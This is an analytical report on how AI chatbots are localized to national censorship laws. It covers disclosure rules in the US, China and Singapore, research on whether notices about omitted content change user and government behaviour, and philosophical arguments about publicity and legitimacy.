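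In July 2026 the Commission proposed to apply this test to AI companies that steer their models. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that consumers expect accuracy because companies have marketed their chatbots as tools that give the best answer they can. The Commission quotes this marketing as evidence, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains. Under this argument, a company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal leaves consumers with a false belief about what they are using.

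On this theory, the secrecy makes the conduct deceptive. The Commission accepts, with conditions, that a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by truthfully describing its model's aims. It has long held that disclosures must be clear and conspicuous, so a notice in the answer would probably meet that standard better than a sentence deep in a model specification. In the gay-rights example, a notice naming the law could remove the deception even if the answer still omitted the court case.

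Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, compliance with a state law would not be a defence against a deception claim. A December 2025 executive order had directed the Commission to address state laws that require changes to models' truthful answers. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example when it announced the proposal. It also argued that federal law overrides such state laws where the two conflict. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC's theory extends deception from what companies claim about a product to how they design it.

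The same reasoning could apply to a restriction that a foreign law requires. The Commission is concerned with intentional steering, so the reasoning would not apply to accidental differences, such as a chatbot being friendlier to a government in one language only because of its training data.

Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, called the Commission's concern speculative because all but one of its examples are hypothetical. He contrasted it with the Oversight Board's study, which measured actual answers. He also called the Commission's idea of consumers' reasonable expectations "amorphous". This is probably the more serious objection, since officials would have to decide which answers were accurate and which were ideological, and could choose to investigate only the slants they disliked.

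The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, had already made a similar argument about the Missouri attorney general's letters to AI companies. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* accused him of treating protected political speech as consumer fraud. The Commission's theory is less intrusive because it lets a company keep any slant it discloses. But a company that believes its answers are balanced would see no slant to disclose, and the Commission might disagree.

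Both commissioners who voted supported asking for public comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final policy statement. Such statements are normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). Even if the Commission adopts one, it would still have to prove deception in each case.

The Commission wouldn't need the new theory if a company broke an explicit promise. If OpenAI left something out of an American user's answer because of a law and gave no notice, the Commission could argue that the company's promise of a notice had misled the user.

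### The warning about foreign censorship

In August 2025 the Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already written to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X. He warned that they might break American law if they censored Americans to satisfy a foreign government's laws, demands or expected demands. He cited the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act as laws that might create such pressure.

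Because the warning mentions expected demands, it also covers compliance before any demand is made. If Google had deliberately made Gemini apply Thai law to an American user, it would have done what Ferguson warned against. A refusal that cites Thai law would not prove that Google did this deliberately, and the Commission would probably need Google's internal records to find out.

The letters did not require companies to report anything, and they may discourage reporting. A developer that published every foreign restriction affecting Americans would give the Commission evidence to use against it. It could reduce that risk by applying each restriction only in the country that demanded it. This would protect Americans from foreign censorship but increase regional variation.

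### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new one. The report must list the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

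The list of languages is the only item that clearly concerns regional variation. Users can learn from it that a model works in Hungarian, but not whether it gives the same facts in Hungarian as in English. The restrictions on use concern what customers may do with the model. A developer could therefore comply while its chatbot withheld political information in one country. The law's protection for whistleblowers also centres on catastrophic risks, so an employee who revealed a political filter might not qualify.

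Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train generative AI systems, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The law does not require a breakdown by language or country, which would be more useful for explaining unintended regional differences.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Crowell & Moring report that in November 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws. Neither the publication nor the reporting duty appears to cover political restrictions. An instruction to favour a foreign government is unlikely to count as a safety incident unless it is linked to physical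 harm or very large financial losses.

Federal bills have also focused mostly on safety. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in 2023, would have gone further towards public disclosure by covering training data and models' limitations, but Congress did not pass it. Neither bill appears to have included regional differences or counts of government requests.

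### How far the law can compel disclosure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. A law requiring reports on regional variation would therefore probably face a court challenge, and the outcome would depend largely on how strictly the court reviewed the law.

The more lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information. Under this test, a state can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and is not unduly burdensome.

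In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California and other western states did not extend this leniency to some of California's reporting requirements for large social networks. The companies had to report twice a year to the state's attorney general on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and on how they acted on such content. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech and would force companies to reveal opinions on contentious subjects. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and concluded that the requirements would probably fail this test. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

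A report of government orders should be easier to defend. In the specimen entry, the developer has to answer only factual questions, such as whether the Ministry of Communications sent an order on 3 March and whether the order cited section 14. It can do so without giving an opinion on homosexuality, public morals or the law. A duty to report how much "disinformation" the chatbot blocked would be much harder to defend, because the developer would first have to decide what counted as disinformation.

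Factual content may not be enough to bring a disclosure rule under *Zauderer*, though. The court in *X Corp.* treated the reports as noncommercial speech, and a developer could argue the same about a six-monthly report on government orders. An in-response notice fits *Zauderer* better because it discloses to customers what the product leaves out, much as Ohio's rule required lawyers to disclose what clients might have to pay.

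The developer could also argue that a notice about gay rights is controversial. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a notice that California required some pregnancy clinics to post. The notice advertised state-funded services, including abortion, which the Court considered a controversial subject. A chatbot's notice would describe only the developer's own product, whereas those clinics had to publicise services that other people offered and that many of the clinics opposed. In a 2019 case about warnings on mobile phones, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a factual statement does not become controversial merely because it relates to a controversial subject.

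Disclosure requirements could also be challenged as too burdensome. A Florida law required social networks to give users a detailed reason for each removal, and a federal appeals court found in 2022 that this was probably too burdensome. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2024 without settling the point. A standard notice that software adds whenever a filter is triggered would take much less work than writing a separate explanation for each answer.

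Some fields in the specimen entry would be safer in court than others. The date, authority, legal basis and products are plain facts. Test results are factual too, but a state that chose the questions would have considerable influence over them. A duty to report "informal pressure" would be riskier because an employee would have to judge whether a minister's call was pressure or ordinary conversation. Requiring a log of contacts, with dates and subjects, would be safer than requiring the company to characterise them.

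FIRE's proposed Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency Act would avoid most of this problem by making federal officials disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. The government has much more freedom to make its employees report on their work than to make companies speak. The proposal would not cover foreign ministries. Covering state officials, such as Missouri's attorney general, would require separate state laws, which FIRE also recommends.

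Federal agencies face fewer constitutional obstacles when they ask questions as customers, because a company that objects can usually decline the contract. This is partly why the most specific American questions about foreign influence appear in procurement rules.

### What China's regulator receives

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and its developer must file information with the authorities. A developer that finds its service generating illegal content must stop the generation, improve the model and report the problem.

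Technical guidance that China issued in 2024 sets numerical thresholds for these safeguards. A developer needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group of questions and no more than 5% of the second. A national standard based on this guidance took effect in November 2025.

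Chinese officials can therefore receive direct measurements of political refusals, which the American rules do not clearly require. The limit on refusing acceptable questions should also discourage some excessive blocking, but it is a weak check because developers prepare the questions themselves and a bland, incomplete answer can still pass.

The public learns much less. China's internet regulator publishes the names of approved services (346 by the end of March 2025), and developers are supposed to display their filing numbers. Users can check whether a chatbot has official approval, but not which words it blocks or which questions it must refuse. In the filing, developers also don't have to compare the mainland service with a version offered abroad.

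### Singapore's card for users

IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, encourages organisations that offer chatbots to publish an information card for users, which it compares to a medical label. The card should cover what the chatbot can do, how reliable and safe it is, how it uses people's data and how to report problems. IMDA chose these subjects after interviewing local users. It recommends that organisations include at least one specific, useful statement on each subject and link to the card when someone first uses the chatbot.

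The guidelines are voluntary, and their main text does not cover regional differences or government requests. A card could include advice for users on checking facts and protecting their passwords but omit that a law had changed the chatbot's answers.

Organisations could still disclose this information under several parts of the guidelines. An organisation with several versions of a chatbot can publish one card that highlights the important differences and explains how users can identify their version. That card could include a localised version. IMDA also suggests updating a card when new filters make the chatbot intervene much more or much less often. Adding a political filter that affected thousands of answers would arguably call for such an update.

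The card is also a more realistic place for general information than a long model specification, because IMDA wants it to be in plain language and easy to find from the chatbot. But it would not tell users which answer was incomplete, and it depends on what the organisation behind the chatbot knows. A Singaporean bank using an American model might not know about a restriction that the developer had trained into it, and IMDA does not expect a business to vouch for details about another company's model that it cannot verify.

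### The rules compared

| Rule | Binding? | Who receives the information | Regional differences covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US budget-office memo, December 2025 | On agencies; the detailed questions are optional | The agency buying the model | Changes to comply with foreign or state regulations; sometimes performance by language |
| GSA contract clause, October 2026 | On vendors whose contracts include it | The government buyer | Changes at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements |
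| Department of Energy clause, 2026 | On vendors whose contracts include it | The department, partly on request | None specifically, though system messages could reveal some |
| FTC warning letters, August 2025 | No new duty | Nobody | Foreign censorship that affects Americans |
| FTC proposed statement, July 2026 | No; it interprets existing law | Consumers, if the company discloses its aims | Deliberate ideological steering, including to comply with state laws |
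| California's SB 53 | Yes | The public; state officials for safety incidents | The languages a model supports, but not differences between them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | The public and state officials | None apparent |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes | The authorities; the public can see that a service is registered | Restrictions in mainland China, without a comparison with other countries |
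| Singapore's chatbot information card | No | Users | None requested, though a card could describe local versions |

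## Do notices and reports change what users and governments do?

No published experiment appears to have measured how users react when a chatbot's answer includes a notice about a law or a government request. The evidence comes from similar cases, such as explained refusals, warnings about biased AI, blocked websites, deleted posts and older disclosure laws. It suggests that notices mostly help people who already want the missing information, and that reports work mainly through the few people whose job is to read them.

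### The steps between a disclosure and a change

In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) examined eight American systems that require organisations to publish facts about their products or practices. They described such a system as a cycle in which people receive the information, understand it and act on it, and the organisation then notices their actions and changes what it does. The cycle can fail at any step.

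Fung and colleagues also distinguish disclosures that change behaviour from those that achieve their purpose. If shoppers use a nutrition label to choose cookies low in calories but high in saturated fat, the label has changed their behaviour without reducing heart disease. Similarly, a chatbot's notice might lead users to switch to a competitor that leaves out the same facts without saying so.

Their example of success is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have to display a hygiene grade in the window, so customers see it as they decide where to eat. Their example of failure is medical error reporting. Most patients ignore hospital report cards and ask their doctor or family instead. Errors also tend to happen when few people are present, so patients and even staff may not know about them. An in-response notice resembles the restaurant grade because users see it at the right moment. An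 omission without a notice is more like the medical error, since users may not know about it.

The restaurant grades may not have worked as well as people thought in 2004. Early research linked them to a fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness. In 2019, however, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the evidence with more data and concluded that an earlier salmonella outbreak had distorted the comparison.

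The same steps look different for each audience of an AI disclosure:

| Audience | Receives it | Understands it | Acts on it | How the developer might respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Sees a notice in the answer | Realises that a law removed something | Searches elsewhere, complains or switches product | Narrows the filter if complaints or lost customers cost enough |
| Journalist | Finds the report or a user's screenshot | Compares countries and companies | Publishes a story | Explains or reverses the restriction to protect its reputation |
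| Regulator | Gets the report directly | Has specialist staff and can ask for records | Investigates, fines or orders a change | Complies or goes to court |
| Government behind the restriction | Reads what the company published | Sees which demands look embarrassing | Withdraws the demand, defends it, threatens the company or makes the next one by telephone | Resists, obeys or stops reporting |

People drop out at each step between being shown a notice and acting on it, and these losses add up quickly. In the specimen entry for Country B, the chatbot displayed 41,300 notices. Suppose each went to a different person, half of them read it, half of those understood it, and one in ten of those looked for the missing information. At these invented rates, only about 1,000 people would have looked. A single newspaper article about the report could easily reach more people than that.

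### How users react to refusals

Users often fail to notice problems with an answer. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes participants who let manipulative chatbot behaviour pass because they trusted the system or doubted their own judgement. One regarded a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact". A notice could help such people because they would not have to become suspicious on their own.

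But users may like a product less when it discloses refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States rate a total of 3,840 chatbot replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful. People liked full answers best, followed by vague, incomplete answers that never mentioned a refusal. The vague answers provoked less than half the negative reaction that flat refusals did, and people also preferred them to refusals with an explanation.

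This gives developers a commercial reason to prefer fluent answers that omit information over honest notices. They may not be acting on it yet, because they use automated scoring systems in training, and the ones that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked the vague answers lowest. The requests in the study concerned safety and privacy, and people might object more to a vague answer if they knew a government was behind it.

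*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations make refusals more acceptable. In the study, 599 people in the United States each saw 18 questions with a mix of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones.

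When the chatbot refused two of the 18 questions, an explanation raised average satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused four, the increase was smaller, from 1.24 to 1.41, and could have been due to chance. Explanations might therefore do little to improve satisfaction with refusals when a chatbot restricts many subjects.

The explanations in this experiment were that the chatbot had found too little or conflicting information. Users might accept a legal explanation more readily, because it doesn't suggest that the model is incompetent, or less readily, if they resent the law. Nahar and colleagues also left out politics and religion. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether a notice works, because a notice that annoys someone still works if it sends them to a better source.

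People may not change their behaviour even when they understand and dislike what an AI system does. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote about political issues with and without AI help. The AI made them seem more opinionated and more privileged, among other distortions. Writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them.

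### Do warnings about bias work?

Experiments on warnings have had mixed results. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with suggestions from a biased AI. The opinions of those who received suggestions moved towards the AI's position, and warning them about the bias before or after the task made no difference.

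DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a warning could make ChatGPT substantially less persuasive if it said which side the bias favoured. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held views on economic policy that most academic economists reject, and had ChatGPT argue for the economists' view. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

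A non-directional notice that AI models have biases their developers try to correct reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan warnings did. This suggests that a vague notice, such as "content restricted by law", might have little influence on how people read the rest of the answer.

The stronger effect has a drawback. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to be truthful, so the partisan warnings made people more resistant to information that was probably correct. In the gay-rights example, a notice about missing campaigns could likewise make users distrust the answer's accurate explanation of marriage law.

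Warnings can also help people reject bad advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that participants making medical decisions followed fewer wrong suggestions when warnings emphasised the AI's risk of error instead of its accuracy. Medical advice can be plainly wrong, however, so the finding may not apply to political answers that are incomplete but contain only true sentences.

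The most encouraging result for short notices comes from a very small experiment. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared how 40 people responded to news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Both disclosures led people to check sources more often, but only the detailed one reduced their trust. If this holds for chatbots, one line with a link to the details might be enough to get people to check other sources.

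### What people do when they can get around censorship

Studies of China offer stronger evidence about behaviour, because researchers could observe what people did when they lost or gained access to information. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied China's sudden block on Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. They tracked posts tagged with a location in mainland China. The average number of daily users in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so a little over half kept using Instagram. To do this they needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through another country.

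VPN Express went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth in a day. Because a VPN also opens other blocked sites, people who wanted their photos back gained access to political information. New Twitter accounts in the mainland sample jumped by more than 600% that day. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, also rose sharply. Almost 80% of the first accounts the new Twitter users followed belonged to entertainers or athletes, so most had not come for politics.

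Instagram users noticed the block because the app stopped working, and they missed the app every day. Someone who reads a notice that a chatbot's answer omits information about campaigns has lost a few sentences that they may not have wanted. But looking elsewhere is easier if other sources remain open, since one more search might be enough. Hobbs and Roberts expect censorship to backfire mainly when it is sudden and the missing content is hard to replace. A chatbot that gradually becomes less informative about one subject meets neither condition.

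*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment that offered some university students in Beijing free, unrequested access to the uncensored internet. Free access alone did not lead students to look for politically sensitive information. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 with 1,400 students, according to the Stanford research brief *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* (SCCEI). Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gives the number as 1,800.

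The researchers also encouraged some students to visit blocked foreign news sites by offering quizzes with small rewards. These students kept reading such news after the encouragement ended. They became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy, and more of them planned to leave China. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to look.

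A notice falls somewhere between giving users access to information and encouraging them to seek it. The notice OpenAI has promised would tell users that something is missing but not what, and nobody pays them to find out. Yang's advice implies that a better notice would name the subject precisely enough for users to search for it. "This answer leaves out a pending court case on same-sex marriage" would be much more useful than "some information is unavailable", though a censorship law might prohibit that much detail.

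People may also look harder for information during a crisis. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the pandemic led more people to get around censorship and exposed them to sensitive information unrelated to the virus. A notice that users normally ignore might matter a lot during an epidemic or a disputed election.

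### Explanations for deleted posts

The largest body of evidence on explaining restrictions to the people they affect comes from Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed a sample of 32 million posts and found that users who received explanations for removals were less likely to have later posts removed. In a companion survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) found that 37% of users did not understand why moderators had removed their post. Users given an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. These are associations from observational data and a survey, and they could arise because moderators gave explanations to users who were already more cooperative.

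Explanations may also influence people they are not addressed to. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) covers 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users in two Reddit communities, and reports that users became more active after seeing explanations addressed to others.

These results are a poor guide to political restrictions. Reddit users want to keep their posts online, while chatbot users want answers to their questions. More importantly, explanations on Reddit succeed when they teach people to follow the rules. If notices about a censorship law taught people in Country B to stop asking about gay rights, the number of restricted answers would fall and the law would become more powerful. A developer should therefore be careful about presenting a fall in restricted answers as good news.

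### The case against relying on disclosure

The broadest argument against mandatory notices is in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), where the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that people skip most of these notices, often fail to understand the rest, and seldom make better decisions because of them. Each notice may look reasonable by itself, but people receive far too many to read. Lawmakers may also choose disclosure when a problem needs stronger action, because disclosure is cheap and popular.

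There is strong evidence that people skip contract terms. In a 2014 study of 48,154 visitors to software companies' websites, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen found that only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. A one-line notice in a chatbot's answer is much harder to miss. But it would compete with the warnings chatbots already give about mistakes, medical advice and data use, and people might stop noticing it after a few weeks.

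Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in a 2005 experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 when this conflict of interest was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. The estimators discounted the advice somewhat after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

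Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure may lead advisers to exaggerate, because they feel morally free to or because they expect people to discount their advice. Similarly, a developer's lawyers might feel more comfortable with a broader filter once its chatbot displays a notice, because users have had fair warning. However, a company's lawyers and engineers don't face the same choice as a single adviser in the coin-jar experiment, and no study appears to have checked whether filters grow after developers add notices. The specimen entry's figures for neighbouring topics would help to show whether they do.

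Disclosure can have the opposite effect when an adviser is able to avoid the conflict. In experiments published in 2014, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts were more likely to turn them down, so that they had nothing to disclose. A developer can likewise turn down a lucrative government contract that comes with political conditions, but it may not be able to avoid a binding law.

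### Experts as readers

A report can work even if almost no ordinary user reads it, which is the best reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider. Fung and colleagues found that environmental groups had turned technical pollution data into rankings of factories that people could search by postcode. Rest of World's investigation of Twitter likewise used a database that most Twitter users have probably never heard of. One competent reader can be enough to start the cycle if others trust and repeat what that reader finds.

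This reply is a better defence of periodic reports than of in-response notices. A journalist can compare six developers' entries for the same law and ask why only one of them restricts advice about HIV. A notice has to be useful to the person reading the answer, though journalists could also learn of a restriction from screenshots of notices.

Experts still need usable data, enough time and an audience. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied 18 transparency policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. Experts may also be scarcest where restrictions are most severe. If Country B has no independent newspapers, foreign journalists might expose the restriction, but Country B's citizens might never see their articles. Regulators avoid some of these problems because they can demand better data and force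 a change without public pressure, but only if the restriction breaks a rule they enforce.

### Do governments respond?

Researchers know almost nothing about whether reports lead governments to ask for less censorship. Requests to Google have multiplied since it began publishing its counts, but nobody knows how many it would have received if it hadn't published them. Researchers could get closer to an answer by measuring how a government's requests to a company change after the company starts reporting, then comparing that with the change in the same government's requests to companies that publish nothing. Those companies would have to share their figures confidentially.

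Some of the effect might never appear in a report. Fung and colleagues note that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution almost a year before the first figures on it came out. An official who expects demands to be published might similarly decide not to send an embarrassing one, so no report would count it.

Publication could also change the form of government pressure without reducing it. Some manufacturers reduced their use of chemicals they had to report but may have switched to unlisted ones that were more toxic. A ministry could similarly replace written orders with telephone calls. Some governments might welcome a high count of requests as proof that they are tough on illegal content. Bangladesh's complaint about Google's labels shows that governments read these reports, but it led to an argument about categories, and there is no sign that it led to fewer requests.

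Governments may care more about in-response notices, because these reach the people they want to keep uninformed. APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes her argument that much of China's censorship works through inconvenience and is weakest when people notice a sudden loss and have a reason to get around it. A government that understood this might allow a chatbot to operate only if it didn't notify users of its restrictions.

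### Could a notice create too much trust?

A notice might make people trust an incomplete answer more than they should. Suppose a chatbot says it has left out information about campaigns for gay rights, but its training also leads it to omit a pending court case. The notice is true, but users could easily assume that the rest of the answer is complete. They might also assume that any answer without a notice is complete.

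There is evidence of both kinds of mistake outside chatbot notices. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, and less when they checked the citations. In a 2020 study of news headlines, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. Nahar and colleagues found that people did not rate a chatbot's other answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer. But a legal notice might suggest that somebody has checked all the other answers, which a refusal for lack of information doesn't.

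An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers would randomly give people one of four answers to the same question:

- a complete answer
- an answer that omits the campaigns, without a notice
- the same incomplete answer with an accurate notice
- an answer that omits both the campaigns and the court case, with a notice that mentions only the campaigns.

Participants would rate how complete the answer was and how much they trusted it, and then could search for more information. If people rated the last answer as highly as the one with a fully accurate notice, its notice would be hiding the second omission. The researchers could then show everyone an incomplete answer on another subject, without a notice, to see whether earlier notices had made people less suspicious. Repeating the test over several weeks would show whether people stop reading the notices.

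Studies of these notices should include participants who live under censorship laws. Most experiments on refusals and warnings recruited Americans, who might react to a notice about a censorship law with curiosity or anger. Someone living under that law might read the same notice as a warning that the question was dangerous, and close the chatbot.

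## Is disclosure enough to make localization legitimate?

Disclosure is not enough to make localization legitimate, although localization is hard to defend without disclosure. A government can openly order a restriction that violates people's rights, and a developer can openly apply it. Knowing about the restriction gives users no reason to accept it.

People who defend disclosure may be making any of three claims. One is that disclosure is sufficient, so any restriction is legitimate once users know about it. Another is that disclosure is necessary, so no secret restriction can be legitimate. The most modest claim is that disclosure improves an arrangement that may still be wrong. In the gay-rights example, someone could prefer an honest notice to a silent omission and still believe that no developer should obey the law.

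Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it has that right. A poll showing broad support for Country B's ban on "promoting" homosexuality would establish only sociological legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is less demanding than justice. People who disagree about what is just still need institutions they can all support, and they would have none if they insisted on perfect ones.

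A government and a developer usually both set the rules for localization, and one can be justified when the other is not. A developer might apply a reasonable law far too broadly, or obey an unreasonable law because every alternative is worse.

### The case for openness

The best-known test of publicity comes from Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The test is hypothetical, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The plan must be able to survive everyone knowing about it, but nobody has to publish anything.

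A developer's plan to present a ruling family's political line as neutral information fails Kant's publicity test, because it depends on users not knowing about it. But a ban on discussing homosexuality passes easily, because a confident government can announce the ban and still enforce it. Kant warned that passing the test does not make a maxim just, since a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his intentions.

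The blog post *Publicity (I)* (2009) criticises the encyclopedia's article for leaving out a later formula, in which Kant approves of maxims that need publicity to succeed. A policy of telling users about every omission meets this condition because it would achieve nothing in secret, but the restriction that causes the omissions does not, because a filter can work whether or not anyone knows about it.

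John Rawls argued for publicity in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), meaning that everyone who takes part in an institution should know its rules and know that the others know them, as if they had all agreed on the rules together. An in-response notice falls short because it tells one user about one answer. A published rulebook lets users see that everyone else can read the same rules, which makes it easier for them to object together.

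Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, applies similar ideas to AI. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. A developer that changes what millions of people read about their government has power in this sense. Lazar argues that justifying power normally takes more than a good purpose. Those who hold it must also stay within proper limits, follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it, which he bases on authorisation by the people subject to it.

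Openness matters to both requirements. People cannot hold a rule-maker to its limits if they cannot tell whether it exceeds them. Lazar also compares authorisation to consent, which means little if people do not know what they are consenting to and cannot withdraw it.

Lazar illustrates the problem with a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. The next day a stranger claims to be a constable and orders you to pick up litter. Even if the claim is true, you have no way to check it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the stranger authority over you. A user who reads that a chatbot cannot answer "because of local law" is in much the same position if nobody has published the law or confirmed that the restriction exists. Users have reason to doubt such explanations, since Gemini referred to Thai law in its reply to a request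 from Australia.

Lazar argues that those who hold power owe explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the person affected by a decision. They do not have to explain every decision, but a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the system as a whole is legitimate. This supports periodic reports at least as much as in-response notices. Reports should also let readers compare the restriction with the law behind it. Lazar gives the example of online copyright, where platforms remove too much to avoid liability and so rewrite the law without anyone's authorisation. A chatbot that blocks more than the law requires also rewrites the law without authorisation.

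Lazar exempts some decisions that are rightly one person's to make, such as certain gifts and personal relationships. A developer might claim the same exemption because its chatbot is its own product, but a decision about what millions of people can learn about a law is hard to place in that category.

### Can secrecy ever be right?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have argued that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. They were arguing against Brad Hooker's view that moral rules must be suitable for people to acknowledge and teach openly. Hooker replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010).

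Localization provides a plausible example for their side. Suppose the ministry in Country B orders a developer to withhold advice about HIV from gay men, and the developer quietly leaves the advice available. If the developer announced this, the ministry would block the chatbot, so the plan fails Kant's test. Yet it may save lives. Lazar's view allows for this case because he accepts that an important enough purpose can sometimes override the need for legitimacy and authority.

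The example does little to excuse secret restrictions, because the developer in it is hiding its refusal to use power against its users. A developer that secretly removes the advice is using that power. A developer can also disclose a restriction while keeping the filter's trigger words secret. So disclosure is usually necessary, except in emergencies where it would cause serious harm.

### The argument from choice

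A different defence of disclosure relies on competition. Users who know that a chatbot leaves something out can switch to another, and those who stay have chosen to. On this view, a restriction is acceptable for the same reason that a religious bookshop's limited selection is. Customers know what kind of shop it is and can go elsewhere.

Brenkert (2009), in *Google, Human Rights, and Moral Compromise*, supports part of this argument. He understands the right to information as a right not to have people with power over you block information you could otherwise reach. It doesn't oblige every company to supply all information. He imagines a search engine called New Hope that lists only evangelical websites. New Hope violates nobody's right to information, because people can search elsewhere, but hiding its policy could make it deceptive. In a case like this, that deception would be the only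 wrong, and disclosing the policy would remove it.

The argument weakens as users have fewer alternatives. A pupil may be able to use only the chatbot that the school has approved. In Country B, every licensed chatbot might apply the same law while the government blocks the foreign ones. Each developer could then say that it is only one source among many, even though all the sources have the same gap. Brenkert argues that companies share responsibility when they act together with a government and their combined actions violate a right.

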